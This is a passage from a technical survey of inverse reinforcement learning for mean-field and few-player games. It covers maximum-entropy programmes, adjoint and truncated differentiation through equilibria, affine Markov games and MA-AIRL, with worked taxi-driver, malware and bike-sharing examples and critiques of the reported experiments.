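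If g has a minimum, then with a small enough constant step the gap between g and that minimum shrinks at least as fast as 1/k, where k is the number of steps. The paper also claims a faster, geometric rate when the features, transition probabilities and state indicators together span the whole space. That condition can never hold, because the transition probabilities and the state indicators both sum to one for every state and action. Adding the same constant to every ξ(s′) leaves g unchanged, so g is always flat in at least one direction. The 1/k rate doesn't depend on the spanning condition, so it still holds.

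### Why the population can't be left free

A researcher without a good estimate of μ^E might optimise over μ and the policy together. Anahtarci and colleagues warn that the solution may then not be an equilibrium, because feature matching loses its guarantee when the population differs from the expert's.

Holding the population fixed can go wrong in the market where crowding has a strong effect. Suppose the drivers there have no entropy bonus and the fare in A is 2.19. In the hard equilibrium, 75 per cent of drivers choose A, both zones pay 0.875, and there are 0.30 pick-ups in A per driver in the market. With the crowd in A fixed at 75 per cent, each driver who chooses A finds a passenger with probability 0.40, so the model matches the 0.30 pick-ups only if 75 per cent of drivers choose A.

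If the crowd is allowed to vary, an even split also gives 0.30 pick-ups. Maximising entropy selects the even split because its entropy is 0.693, compared with 0.562 for the real equilibrium. But at x = 0.50, zone A pays 1.31 and B only 0.75, so every driver in B would want to move. Pairing the even-split policy with the observed crowd of 0.75 isn't an equilibrium either, because although no driver could gain by deviating, the policy wouldn't reproduce that crowd.

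### Two malware examples

Anahtarci and colleagues tested the programme on two versions of the malware game. In the smaller one, a computer is healthy or infected. A healthy computer whose owner does nothing becomes infected with probability 0.9, a repair costs 0.4, and being infected costs 0.2 plus the infected share of the population. With γ = 0.8, they computed a hard equilibrium in which 35 per cent of computers are infected. Owners always repair an infected computer and repair a healthy one 39 per cent of the time. They randomise when the computer is healthy because repairing and waiting then cost the same at this level of infection.

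The recovered policy repairs healthy computers with probability 0.3907 and infected ones with probability 1.00. This is very close, but the entropy principle contributed little, because the state totals, the invariance condition and the total number of repairs together leave only one feasible policy.

The larger version has ten infection levels from 0 to 0.9. The expert always repairs at level 0.7 and above and never repairs below it. The recovered policy repairs with probability 0.13 at level 0.6 and 0.82 at level 0.7, and is closer to the expert's elsewhere. Here, too, the constraints allow only the expert's policy, and the remaining error comes from the exponential formula for ν. The formula gives every action positive probability, so if an expert never takes some action, it can only approach that expert's policy as the multipliers grow without limit. For such an expert, g has no minimum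 at finite parameters, and the fitted weights depend partly on when the researcher stops the search.

The experiments compare policies but don't check the fitted cost weights against the true ones, which were known. They therefore confirm that the programme can reproduce behaviour, but not that it recovers the reward.

### Nonlinear rewards and changing populations

In their 2025 paper on kernels, Anahtarci and colleagues drop the assumption of a linear reward. The reward is now a weighted sum of similarities to reference points, plus a separate term for each state that comes from the invariance constraint:

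r(s, a) = λ(s) + Σᵢ αᵢ · k( (s, a, μ^E), (sᵢ, aᵢ, μ^E) ),

where k is the kernel, i numbers the reference points, and the unknowns are λ and α. The reward can be a curved function of the original state, but it is still linear in the unknowns. The ordinary soft Bellman equations therefore apply at the fixed population, and the gradient of the log-likelihood is again the expert's feature totals minus the learner's. One solves the soft Bellman equations by repeated updates, then a linear system for the visitation frequencies.

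The numerical example is the routing game mentioned earlier, which has four congestion levels and two routes. The expert takes the main road 85 per cent of the time in light traffic but only 20 per cent in heavy traffic. The kernel reward, with 12 parameters, recovered these probabilities with an error of 0.10 per cent. A linear reward with 10 parameters had an error of 11.60 per cent, predicting 73 per cent in light traffic and 48 per cent in heavy traffic.

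This comparison is weak evidence about kernels in general. The linear reward had separate terms for the congestion level and the route but none for their combination, so it couldn't represent a preference that depends on congestion. Anahtarci and colleagues left out the combination terms on purpose, noting that including them would have made a perfect fit trivial. The kernel reward had a reference point at each of the eight combinations of level and route, so it could assign any value to each one. The features also came from the expert's exact policy, so the test involved no sampling error.

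The stated expert is not quite in equilibrium either. It has 5 per cent of drivers in heavy traffic, but applying the printed transition probabilities and policy for one step raises this to 7.9 per cent. The example shows that the algorithm can match a given policy at a given population, but that population would change if the method did not hold it fixed.

The convergence proof requires a step size that becomes very small as γ approaches 1. In the example, where γ = 0.9, the search converged with a step size of 0.003, more than ten times the largest the theorem covers.

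The same paper extends the method to games with a final step, in which the population changes over time. The researcher estimates a population distribution μₜ^E for each step and requires the learner to match both the population and the features at that step. With separate reward parameters θₜ for each step, the dual function is convex, and its gradient consists of the feature differences at each step. The number of parameters grows with the number of steps, and the recovered reward may change over time even if the expert's doesn't.

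Anahtarci and colleagues state that this problem has no log-likelihood form, because setting the gradient of the log-likelihood to zero would match only the totals summed over time. That is true if all steps share the same parameters. With separate parameters, the derivation for a fixed environment applies at every step and gives

∂L/∂θₜ = γᵗ · ( expert's expected features at t − learner's expected features at t ).

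The dual function is then just the negative of the log-likelihood, so the distinction makes no practical difference.

### Average reward

In June 2026, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* extended the linear and kernel versions to experts who maximise their long-run average reward instead of a discounted total. Average reward suits systems that run continuously, such as a communications network, where a delay tomorrow matters as much as one today.

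Without a discount factor, the soft Bellman update is no longer a contraction, and adding a constant to all the values leaves the equations unchanged. The paper restores the contraction by subtracting the part of the transition probabilities that is the same for every state and action. For example, if every action leads to the same random restart with probability at least 0.1, subtracting that 0.1 leaves transition probabilities that add up to 0.9, and the update contracts as it would with a discount factor of 0.9. The paper also assumes that every policy leads to a unique long-run distribution, whatever the starting state.

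Given the same population and features, the discounted and average-reward programmes select the same policy. In the discounted programme, the population starts at μ^E and stays there, so the factor 1/(1 − γ) multiplies both sides of the feature constraint and the whole objective. This factor cancels, leaving the average-reward programme. The criterion does affect the reward that explains the policy, because the state-dependent part λ(s) has to compensate for how much the agent values the future.

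The paper reports two numerical examples, a malware game and a kernel model of consumer choice. In both, the recovered policies closely match the expert's.

### What each method assumes about the expert

MF-AIRL assumes that the demonstrations come from a unique soft equilibrium. MFIRL and the entropy programmes assume a hard equilibrium, which need not be unique. The entropy programme also works for a soft expert whose reward is linear in the features. The soft expert's policy has the highest entropy of all policies with the same feature totals and population, since otherwise the expert could have gained entropy without losing reward. The programme therefore returns exactly that policy. For a hard expert, it returns an equilibrium policy that may be more random than the expert's.

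The inferred reward is more sensitive than the policy to whether the observer assumes soft or hard choices. In both of the following cases, the observer reproduces the recorded shares perfectly but infers the wrong fare. When drivers have no entropy bonus and the fare in A is 1.50, 80 per cent of them choose A. An observer who assumes soft choices with β = 1 solves 0.6 · θ − 0.9 = log(0.8/0.2) and infers a fare of 3.81. If instead 63.4 per cent choose A because the fare is 2.00 and β = 1, an observer who assumes a hard equilibrium concludes that both zones must pay the same and infers 1.20.

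All these methods also assume that the agents were responding to the recorded population. Suppose the drivers split evenly yesterday and respond to that split today. With a fare of 2.00, 67.9 per cent of them now go to A. A researcher who records today's choices and treats today's crowd as an equilibrium infers a fare of 2.41. Using yesterday's crowd instead gives the correct fare of 2.00, so the plug-in method can handle a population that is still adjusting if the researcher knows which crowd the agents were responding to.

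## Differentiating through the equilibrium

The plug-in method needs records of individual agents' choices and a good estimate of the population distribution. Sometimes researchers have only aggregate counts, such as the number of bicycles at each station, or counts that cover only some times and places. They then have to compute the equilibrium for each candidate reward, compare it with the data and adjust θ. This is a bilevel problem, in which an outer search over θ contains an inner search for the equilibrium.

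The outer search needs the equilibrium gradient, but the calculation never has to form the large matrix ∂Γ/∂μ or invert I − ∂Γ/∂μ.

### One adjoint system per update

Let L(μ, θ) be the objective to minimise, such as the squared difference between the predicted and observed populations. The chain rule and the formula for dμ/dθ give

dL/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + ∂L/∂μ · (I − ∂Γ/∂μ)⁻¹ · ∂Γ/∂θ.

Multiplying the last three factors from right to left produces the whole of dμ/dθ, with one column for each reward parameter. Multiplying from left to right produces only a single vector w, which solves the adjoint system

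(I − ∂Γ/∂μ)ᵀ w = ∂L/∂μ.

The gradient is then

dL/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (∂Γ/∂θ)ᵀ w.

Each entry of w measures how much the objective would change if slightly more agents moved into one state at one time step and everyone else then reacted. To find w, one can start from zero and repeat

w ← (∂Γ/∂μ)ᵀ w + ∂L/∂μ.

Thöni and colleagues prove that this iteration converges to the exact gradient if a round of adjustment is a smooth contraction.

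For the drivers, suppose the observed share in zone A is 0.70 and the model predicts a share of 0.634 at a candidate fare of 2.00. With the objective ½(x − 0.70)², ∂L/∂x is −0.066. Since ∂Γ/∂x is −0.348, the iteration gives −0.066, −0.043, −0.051 and −0.048, and settles at −0.049. Multiplying by the direct effect of the fare, 0.159, gives a gradient of −0.0078, so the update raises the fare.

This saves nothing with one state variable and one parameter, but in the earlier game with 1,000 states and 50 time steps, w takes up 400 kilobytes, compared with 20 gigabytes for the matrix. Backpropagation, which differentiates a program by working backwards through its steps, computes the product (∂Γ/∂μ)ᵀ w in the time of a few rounds of adjustment. If each iteration reduces the error by 10 per cent, 132 iterations reduce it to less than a millionth of its original size, whereas forming the matrix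 would take 50,000 pairs of passes. The size of the adjoint system doesn't depend on the number of reward parameters, so θ can be the weights of a neural network.

Including the reaction also changes where the search ends. In the earlier market with strong crowding, the ordinary update moved away from the true fare of 4.93 on both sides. The researcher can instead use the equilibrium gradient to minimise the squared difference in pick-ups. At a candidate fare of 4.00, the learner makes too many pick-ups. The gradient takes into account that a higher fare would reduce them, so the update raises the fare. At 6.00, it lowers the fare. With small steps, any search that starts above 2.65 reaches 4.93, but one that starts below 2.65 still ends at 1.25, because that fare also matches the pick-up total exactly. Only other data, such as the drivers' choices, can rule out 1.25.

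### Backpropagating through the solver

One can also backpropagate through every iteration of the equilibrium solver, which is called unrolling. This gives the exact derivative of whatever the solver returned, even if it stopped early, whereas the adjoint formula is exact only at an exact equilibrium. Unrolling requires memory for the intermediate results of every iteration, though checkpointing reduces this by storing only some of them and recomputing the rest.

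Liu, Chow and Wu Fung (2026) compare these options in *Truncated Differentiation Through Primal-Dual Solvers for Inverse Potential Mean-Field Games*. In their games, agents move across a space towards a target distribution. The researchers use population densities over time to infer a map of how easily agents can move at each place. These are potential games, meaning that the equilibrium also minimises a single convex objective. For each update of the map, the solver takes 100 small steps, starting from the previous solution. The proposed method runs all 100 steps but backpropagates through only the last few.

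In one spatial dimension, with complete data and no noise, the results were:

| Method | Error in the recovered map | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling all 100 steps | 0.95% | 32.3 s | 142.6 MB |
| Unrolling with checkpointing | 0.94% | 38.7 s | 64.1 MB |
| Implicit differentiation (adjoint system) | 0.94% | 69.4 s | 64.1 MB |
| Last 10 steps only | 1.13% | 13.2 s | 48.1 MB |
| Last 5 steps only | 2.51% | 12.1 s | 48.1 MB |

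The three methods that use the whole derivative recovered the map equally well. Solving the adjoint system used less than half the memory of plain unrolling but took twice as long. Checkpointing saved as much memory in little more than half the adjoint method's time. The adjoint method is therefore not always the fastest, especially when the solver's steps take little compute.

At an exact equilibrium where the derivative exists, backpropagating through the last r steps is equivalent to solving the adjoint equation iteratively and stopping after r steps. For the drivers, this gives the partial sums of the earlier series of reactions, whose first term is the sensitivity with the crowd held fixed. Even one round gives the right sign in this example, because each round is a complete best response.

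Each step in Liu and colleagues' solver makes much less progress, and backpropagating through only the last one failed. Early in training, the resulting gradient had a positive cosine with a reference gradient from implicit differentiation at only 2 of 15 checkpoints. Backpropagating through ten steps gave a positive cosine at all 15, with a median of 0.96. The ten-step gradient still differed from the reference by a median of 64 per cent of the reference's length, so the method relies on a roughly correct direction rather than an accurate gradient.

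Memory matters more on larger grids. On a 128 × 128 grid with 64 time steps, plain unrolling failed when it tried to allocate 172 gigabytes on a 48-gigabyte processor. Checkpointing finished in 927 seconds with an error of 1.48 per cent. Backpropagating through ten steps took 179 seconds and used about as much memory as checkpointing, but its error was 2.92 per cent. On a 64 × 64 grid, one of three ten-step runs ended with an error of 72.2 per cent, while the worst run with full unrolling had an error of 4.95 per cent. Some runs became unstable after the fit to the data stopped improving, so a researcher can't simply leave the search running.

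When the data were noisy and covered only half the time steps, noise affected the error more than the choice of derivative did. The error was 9.50 per cent with full unrolling and 9.49 per cent with the 25-step version, with a spread between runs of almost 3 percentage points. The 25-step version used about a quarter of the memory and half the time that full unrolling needed.

### Other bilevel methods

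The choice between unrolling and an adjoint recurs in other work on inverse mean-field games. Yan, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *A Globally Convergent Flow for Time-Dependent Mean Field Games*, object that many bilevel methods tie the gradient to a particular solver. Changing the solver, or the number of steps it takes, then changes the gradient calculation too. They instead collect the backward equation for values and the forward equation for the population into a single system F(z, θ) = 0, where z contains both unknowns. Differentiating this system at its solution gives

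dz/dθ = −(∂F/∂z)⁻¹ · ∂F/∂θ.

Solving an adjoint system again avoids computing the inverse. The formula doesn't depend on how the solver found z, so any accurate enough solver works. In Yan and colleagues' main problem, θ gives the cost of being at each place, and the data are noisy measurements of the population and the cost at some points.

They also use Gauss–Newton steps, which replace the equilibrium by a straight-line approximation in θ and solve the resulting least-squares problem. In the driver example with an observed share of 0.70, the correct fare is 2.61. One Gauss–Newton step from 2.00, where dx/dθ is 0.118, gives

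2.00 + (0.70 − 0.634)/0.118 ≈ 2.56.

The same step with the fixed-crowd sensitivity gives 2.42, because it overestimates how strongly drivers respond to a higher fare.

In potential games, an equilibrium can instead be found by minimizing a single objective. Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *A bilevel optimization method for inverse mean-field games*, keep this inner problem convex, with linear constraints, while they search for unknown obstacles or movement costs. An adjoint can then be derived from that problem's optimality conditions. Yan and colleagues differentiate the equilibrium equations directly, so their method also covers games without such an objective.

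Policy iteration avoids differentiating the whole equilibrium. *A Policy Iteration Method for Inverse Mean Field Games* (2024) breaks the problem into a sequence of linear equations and linear inverse problems, and proves that the method converges at a linear rate. It uses partial observations of agents' value functions (their optimal costs), which records of behaviour don't usually contain.

One can also drop the inner search and optimise θ and the population together, with the equilibrium equations as constraints. This requires no derivative of the equilibrium, but the optimisation problem is larger, and the population may not be in equilibrium until the search ends.

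### When the derivative exists

The bilevel methods need a differentiable model of how rewards and transition probabilities respond to populations that nobody has observed. The equilibrium must also be locally unique, and the matrix in the linear system must be invertible. If there are several equilibria, the gradient applies only to the one the solver found.

A contraction guarantees that the matrix is invertible, but it isn't necessary. With an entropy weight of 0.1, the drivers' equilibrium is x = 0.872 and ∂Γ/∂x is −1.674, so the simple adjoint iteration and repeated adjustment both diverge. But 1 − ∂Γ/∂x is 2.674, which is easily inverted. Averaging each new value equally with the previous one makes both iterations converge, because each step then multiplies the error by −0.337. Thöni and colleagues use the same averaging in their equilibrium solver.

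Differentiability can fail even when the equilibrium is unique. Liu and colleagues split the flow between neighbouring places into two one-way flows, many of which are exactly zero in equilibrium. At some of these zeros, a small change in the map can start a flow, while the opposite change can leave it at zero. Such points occurred even at the true map, so the theorem that more steps lead to the exact gradient doesn't cover the experiments.

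### Players who affect one another's rewards

The same approach works for a limited number of distinct players. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Soft-Bellman Equilibrium in Affine Markov Games*, give each player its own states, actions and transition probabilities. Players affect one another only through their rewards, never through transitions. If yʲ lists the visitation frequencies of player j, the rewards of player i are

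rⁱ = bⁱ + Σⱼ Cⁱʲ yʲ.

The vector b contains the part of the reward that doesn't depend on anyone's behaviour, and the matrix C contains the effects of behaviour. A soft-Bellman equilibrium requires every player's policy to satisfy the soft Bellman equations under these rewards. Stacking all players into one vector y gives

log y = log(Ky) + b + Cy − Hᵀv

Hy = q.

Here Ky replaces each state-action frequency with the total for that state, so log y − log(Ky) is the log policy. The term −Hᵀv is the discounted value of the next state minus the value of the current one. The first line therefore restates log π = Q − V. The second line requires the visits to each state to equal the starts there, q, plus discounted arrivals from other states.

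An equilibrium exists if zᵀCⁱⁱz is never positive for any player i, meaning that the player's own block Cⁱⁱ does not make its reward rise with its own frequencies. If zᵀCz is never positive for the whole matrix C, the equilibrium is also unique. This is another version of the condition that crowds repel.

The driver example fits this form. The expected fare in zone A is θ − (θ/2)x, so b is θ and the corresponding entry of C is −θ/2. One "player" can represent the whole population, because the definition has each player take its reward as given even when its own frequencies affect that reward. The example fits only because the chance of finding a passenger affects only pay. If a passenger also took the driver to another district, crowding would change the transition probabilities, which an affine game can't represent.

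To infer b and C, Chen, Yu and colleagues minimise ‖y − ŷ‖², where ŷ contains the observed frequencies. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the two equilibrium conditions with respect to y and v. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Solve for the equilibrium y under the current b and C.
2. Solve Jᵀw = (y − ŷ, 0), and let u be the part of w that corresponds to y.
3. Replace b by b + 2αu and C by C + 2αu yᵀ, where α is the step size, then project both onto the sets of permitted values.

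Solving one linear system therefore gives the gradient with respect to every entry of C. The projection can also restrict C to values that satisfy the uniqueness condition, which keeps the search away from rewards with several equilibria. The methods described earlier don't prevent the search from reaching such rewards.

If J is singular, the algorithm uses its pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest least-squares solution. This keeps the program running, but the result is not a derivative. In the earlier market where crowds attract, the inverse at the even split grows without limit as k approaches 4. At k = 4 the pseudoinverse is zero, so the update would stop where the population is most sensitive.

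If the uniqueness condition holds, the discount factor is below 1, and all frequencies are positive, then J is invertible and the pseudoinverse only protects against rounding errors. The pseudoinverse is quick to compute for a small game, but *Aerial GRIPPER* (2026) reports that explicit matrix inversions made an earlier inverse-game method computationally impractical. *Aerial GRIPPER* instead computes the gradient iteratively, using products of a second-derivative matrix and a vector.

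### Two predators and their prey

Chen, Yu and colleagues tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with two predators and one prey. Each predator could move in four directions or stay still, and an episode ended when both had the prey within reach. The demonstrations came from policies trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning, not from a soft-Bellman equilibrium. They discarded short trajectories and cut the rest to six steps, which left 100. They estimated the transition probabilities from the same data.

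The baseline used the same algorithm with C fixed at zero, so it fitted each player separately. Over ten random starting points, the coupled method stopped after 31.0 ± 3.6 iterations and the baseline after 50.0 ± 31.3. The final value of ‖y − ŷ‖² was below 1 for the coupled method and above 590.7 on average for the baseline. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the fitted and observed policies was at least two orders of magnitude lower for the coupled method.

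These results don't show that coupling was needed to explain the data. For any positive frequencies that satisfy Hy = q, setting C = 0, v = 0 and b = log y − log(Ky) solves the equilibrium conditions exactly. Unless the experiment restricted b, the baseline could therefore have fitted the frequencies as closely as the coupled method did, and its large error arose because its search stopped before reaching that fit. The coupled model also has 141,000 entries in b and C to fit only 375 frequencies (25 cells × five actions × three players).

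A better test would change one player's behaviour and check whether the fitted game predicts how the others respond. The baseline can't predict any response, because its players ignore one another.

### Fitting a game to population flows

Thöni and colleagues infer the parameters of a mean-field game from the movement of the population alone, without seeing any agent's actions or rewards. Time is continuous, and agents control the rates at which they switch between a finite number of states. A neural network with weights θ outputs the unknown parameters, which may include transition rates as well as costs and may depend on time and the population.

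For each observed trajectory, the solver starts from the observed initial distribution and a guess of the later ones, and repeats the backward and forward passes, with averaging, until the distributions converge. The adjoint iteration then gives the derivative of the squared error with respect to the game's parameters, and backpropagation through the network gives the derivative with respect to θ.

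If the parameters depend on the population, the solver would normally have to re-evaluate the network every time its estimate of the population changed. Thöni and colleagues avoid this by evaluating the network once on the observed distributions, so the solver receives parameters that depend only on time. This resembles the plug-in method, but it fixes the population only in the network's input. The agents still respond to the population that the solver computes.

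The shortcut makes no difference if the model's equilibrium matches the data exactly. Otherwise, the resulting error in the equilibrium is at most

( L₁L₂/(1 − κ) ) × (largest gap between the observed population and the equilibrium computed without the shortcut).

L₁ bounds how much the network's output changes with the population, L₂ bounds how much the result of a round of adjustment changes with the parameters, and κ is the contraction factor. With L₁ = L₂ = 1 and κ = 0.9, a gap of 0.01 could cause an error of up to 0.10. The shortcut is therefore least reliable when agents react strongly to one another or the model fits poorly. A network that depends on the population also needs an observed population as input. No such observation exists for a future event, so a forecast would have to solve for the network's output and the equilibrium together.

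### Four test systems

Thöni and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems and two real ones:

- Crowd motion: agents move between three states and pay for crowding and for switching faster or slower than a standard rate. The unknown is the weight on the switching cost.
- Cybersecurity: computers are defended or unprotected and infected or susceptible. The unknowns are eight infection and recovery rates, while the agents' costs are known.
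- Influenza: susceptible people choose how much contact to have. The unknowns are the infection rate, the recovery rate and the costs of illness and of reduced contact.
- Bicycle sharing: riders in Manhattan choose stations and dislike crowded ones. The unknowns are the normal rates of travel between stations and the riders' costs.

In the crowd model, the fitted populations closely followed the simulated ones, and the error in the switching cost fell during training. As noise in the observations increased, the predicted populations became less accurate, but the estimated costs stayed roughly right. The same procedure recovered the parameters of a related model in which a planner minimises the population's total cost, provided the researcher knows a planner is in control.

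The agents in these models choose best responses without an entropy bonus. In the crowd and bicycle models, a quadratic penalty on the switching rate makes the best response vary continuously with the population, with kinks where a rate reaches its limit. In the cybersecurity model, owners either update their protection or don't, so the best response can jump. The proof that the gradient is exact doesn't cover such jumps, but the fit still worked in practice.

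The influenza data came from 279 flu seasons in individual US states, each 30 weeks long. The share of positive tests stood in for the infected share of the population, and there were no data on the susceptible or recovered shares. On later seasons, the model captured the size and duration of the peak, with an average error of 0.0044 and a standard deviation of 0.0136. This is evidence that the model can describe flu activity, but it doesn't confirm the inferred penalty for avoiding contact.

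### Bicycle stations in Manhattan

The bicycle data covered five neighbouring Citi Bike stations, with a sixth state for the rest of the network. In the game, the rate at which riders travel from station x to station y is

max( 0, normal rate − [ c·μ(y) + u(y) − u(x) ] / (2b) ).

Here u is the expected future cost from a station, c is the cost of crowding and b is the cost of departing from the normal rate. The model also learns the cost of ending the day at each station. Thöni and colleagues compared this game with a baseline in which riders follow the normal rates without planning or reacting to crowds. They fitted both to weekdays and tested them on later weekdays and weekends.

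| Normal rates over the day | Model | Weekday error (× 10⁻³) | Weekend error (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | No strategic agents | 1.32 | 3.09 |
| Constant | Game | 0.77 | 3.14 |
| Linear in time | No strategic agents | 0.83 | 3.07 |
| Linear in time | Game | 0.73 | 3.18 |
| Linear in time | Game with a neural-network cost | 0.67 | 3.19 |

The game reduced the weekday error by 41.7 per cent when normal rates were constant but by only 12.0 per cent when they could change linearly. Replacing the crowding cost with a neural network increased the second reduction to 19.3 per cent. The baseline is a special case of the game, so the game has more ways to fit the data, and neither version of the baseline could reproduce separate morning and evening peaks. The comparison doesn't include a baseline whose rates vary freely over the day, so some of the apparent strategic behaviour may be a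 commuting timetable that the tested baselines couldn't represent.

Both models failed at weekends. Their errors were roughly two to five times as large as on weekdays, and the game did slightly worse than the baseline. Both predicted commuting peaks on a rainy Saturday, when few people rode, and on a sunny Sunday, when leisure trips were spread over the day. The parameters describe what weekday commuters do at particular hours, and they didn't carry over to people riding for other reasons.

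Thöni and colleagues also simulated a station closure from 14:45 to 17:30, announced in advance. In the baseline nothing changes until 14:45, but in the game riders start avoiding the station earlier because they take the future cost into account. A model without planning can't produce this response unless someone adds it by hand. However, the researchers had no real closure to compare the simulation with, and the early response follows from the assumption that riders know about the closure and plan for it.

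## Games with a few players

A car merging onto a motorway directly changes what the car behind it does, whereas one bicycle rider has no noticeable effect on the crowd at a station. A Markov game describes interactions like the merge. In each state s, every player i picks an action aᵢ, and the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ). Each player i then receives its own reward rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ), so players can have different goals. Unlike in the affine games described earlier, players can also affect each other's transitions.

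### The other players as part of the environment

Write a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone except player i, and π₋ᵢ for their policies. The transition probabilities that player i effectively faces are

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over all combinations of the others' actions. A change in any player's reward changes that player's policy, and therefore everyone else's environment.

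Suppose the two-zone taxi market has only two drivers and one passenger in each zone. A trip pays θ = 2 in A and 1 in B. If both drivers choose the same zone, each has an even chance of getting the passenger. If the other driver chooses A with probability x, a driver's chance of getting a passenger is again 1 − x/2 in A and (1 + x)/2 in B, but x is now one driver's policy instead of a population share.

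This makes x harder to estimate. In a market with a thousand drivers, one evening's records give the share in A quite accurately. With two drivers, the researcher sees only one choice by the other driver each evening, and so needs many evenings on which that driver was in the same state and followed the same policy. The number of states also grows quickly. Three players on a 5 × 5 grid have 15,625 joint positions, and 100 recorded games of six steps can visit at most 600 of them.

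### Conditioning on what the others did

Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the other players' recorded actions directly instead of estimating their policies. Their method, MA-AIRL, defines equilibrium in a new way, as the long-run distribution of choices when players revise them one at a time. For example, two drivers each start with a provisional choice of zone. One driver at a time then sees the other's current choice and picks again, choosing each zone with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. After enough revisions, the probability of each pair of choices settles at a fixed value, whatever the starting choices.

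At θ = 2, a driver who sees the other in A expects 1 from either zone and picks each with probability 0.5. A driver who sees the other in B expects 2 from A and 0.5 from B, and picks A with probability 0.818. In the long run, both drivers are in B 6.9 per cent of the time, and each of the other three outcomes occurs 31.0 per cent of the time.

In a game with several steps, the same process runs in every state, working backwards from the last step. A Q value that includes expected future rewards and the player's own entropy bonus replaces the immediate reward. The equilibrium is always unique, even in games where players want to meet, which can have several ordinary soft equilibria.

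Maximum likelihood would require the probability of each combination of actions, π(a₁, …, aₙ | s), which usually has no closed form. Its conditional probabilities are much simpler, so Yu and colleagues replace the joint probability with their product, called a pseudolikelihood. For a game with one step, its logarithm is

Σᵢ [ rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − log Σₐ′ exp rᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ) ].

Each inner sum covers only one player's actions. With five players and five actions each, that makes 25 terms instead of the 3,125 combinations in the joint distribution. The gradient is also familiar:

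Σᵢ E[ ∂rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)/∂θ − Σₐ′ πᵢ(a′ | a₋ᵢ) · ∂rᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ)/∂θ ].

For a linear reward, this is the expert's features minus the learner's, with the other players' actions fixed at their recorded values. Those actions don't depend on θ, so there is no reaction term.

In the example, the driver chose A in half of the shifts in which the other driver was in A, so the log-odds of choosing A are 0. Setting the model's log-odds, θ/2 − 1, equal to 0 gives θ = 2. The shifts in which the other driver was in B give the same value.

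For larger games, MA-AIRL trains a discriminator and a sampler for each player, much as MF-AIRL does for a population. It needs a simulator of the game but no formula for the transition probabilities.

### When the conditional probabilities mislead

According to the theorem behind MA-AIRL, with enough demonstrations, the pseudolikelihood's gradient is zero at a point that maximises the true likelihood. The proof assumes that each player's conditional probability in the data equals the one the player used when reconsidering. This holds for the two drivers and for any game in which all players share the same reward. Yu and colleagues expect it to hold approximately in other games.

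Pseudolikelihood estimation can fail badly when players have opposite goals. Suppose a police officer wants to be in the same zone as an unlicensed taxi driver, the driver wants to be in the other zone, and each gains k from succeeding. If the next player to reconsider is chosen at random, the officer creates matches as fast as the driver breaks them. All four outcomes then have probability 0.25 for every value of k. Given either player's zone, the other is equally likely to be in either zone, so the pseudolikelihood gives k = 0, as if neither cared where the other was.

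The equilibrium also assumes that players' choices within a step are correlated. Mehr, Wang and colleagues, in *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, instead assume that players act independently given the state, because no one needs to know another's action before choosing. Two drivers who choose independently at θ = 2 each go to A with probability 0.634, the same as in the large market. Applying the pseudolikelihood to their choices gives an estimated fare of about 1.75 instead of the true 2.00. If the observer must also infer how much drivers lose by sharing a zone, the estimated loss is zero, because neither driver's choice varies with the other's.

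The error should be smaller in games with many short steps, because players can see where the others have moved and respond at the next step. Most of the interaction therefore passes through the state.

### How well MA-AIRL recovers rewards

Yu and colleagues tested the method in three simulated games in which agents move around a plane. In navigation, three agents work together to reach three landmarks. In communication, a speaker guides a listener to a landmark. In keep-away, one agent tries to reach a target landmark while an adversary that doesn't know which landmark is the target tries to block the agent. The demonstrations were 200 episodes of 50 steps each, from agents trained on the true rewards by multi-agent reinforcement learning.

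*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses MA-GAIL as its baseline, an imitation method that also trains a discriminator for each player. The table shows the paper's reported correlations between the learned reward signals and the true rewards. Rank correlation compares only the ordering, while linear correlation also compares the sizes of the differences.

| Game | Rank: MA-GAIL | Rank: MA-AIRL | Linear: MA-GAIL | Linear: MA-AIRL |
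|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.792 | 0.934 | 0.556 | 0.882 |
| Communication | 0.879 | 0.936 | 0.612 | 0.848 |
| Keep-away, average of both agents | 0.538 | 0.721 | 0.445 | 0.694 |

MA-AIRL did better than MA-GAIL in every game, but MA-GAIL is a weak baseline for recovering rewards. When it imitates the expert perfectly, its discriminator outputs one half everywhere and so contains no information about the reward. In navigation, MA-GAIL's linear correlation with the true reward was high early in training and then fell, while MA-AIRL's stayed high.

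The results on behaviour are more mixed. In navigation, MA-AIRL's return of −47.5 was closer to the experts' −43.2 than MA-GAIL's −52.8 was. In keep-away, an expert agent earned −6.80 against an expert adversary, −6.92 against MA-GAIL's adversary and −7.37 against MA-AIRL's. Yu and colleagues count MA-AIRL's result as the best because its adversary was harder to beat. But that adversary imitated the expert adversary less accurately than MA-GAIL's did.

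These games had only two or three agents. Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020) note in *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic* that MA-AIRL needs many simulated interactions and that it was unknown whether it could handle many agents. Their version trains the policies on stored past interactions, so it needs fewer new ones, especially when there are more agents. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists other methods based on MA-AIRL, including one for biological research and one for distributed systems.

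### Two-step estimators in economics

Economists had faced the same problem when studying firms that compete over many years. Solving such a game again for every candidate set of parameters can take weeks. Bajari, Benkard and Levin (2007), in *Estimating Dynamic Models of Imperfect Competition*, avoid this by splitting the estimation into two steps:

1. Estimate each firm's policy and the transition probabilities from the data.
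2. Find the parameters for which those policies satisfy the optimality conditions of an equilibrium.

This is the plug-in method for a few players. It averages over the others' estimated policies, whereas MA-AIRL conditions on their actual choices. For the two independent drivers, the first step gives x = 0.634, and the second step recovers the true fare of 2.00 using the same calculation as in the large market.

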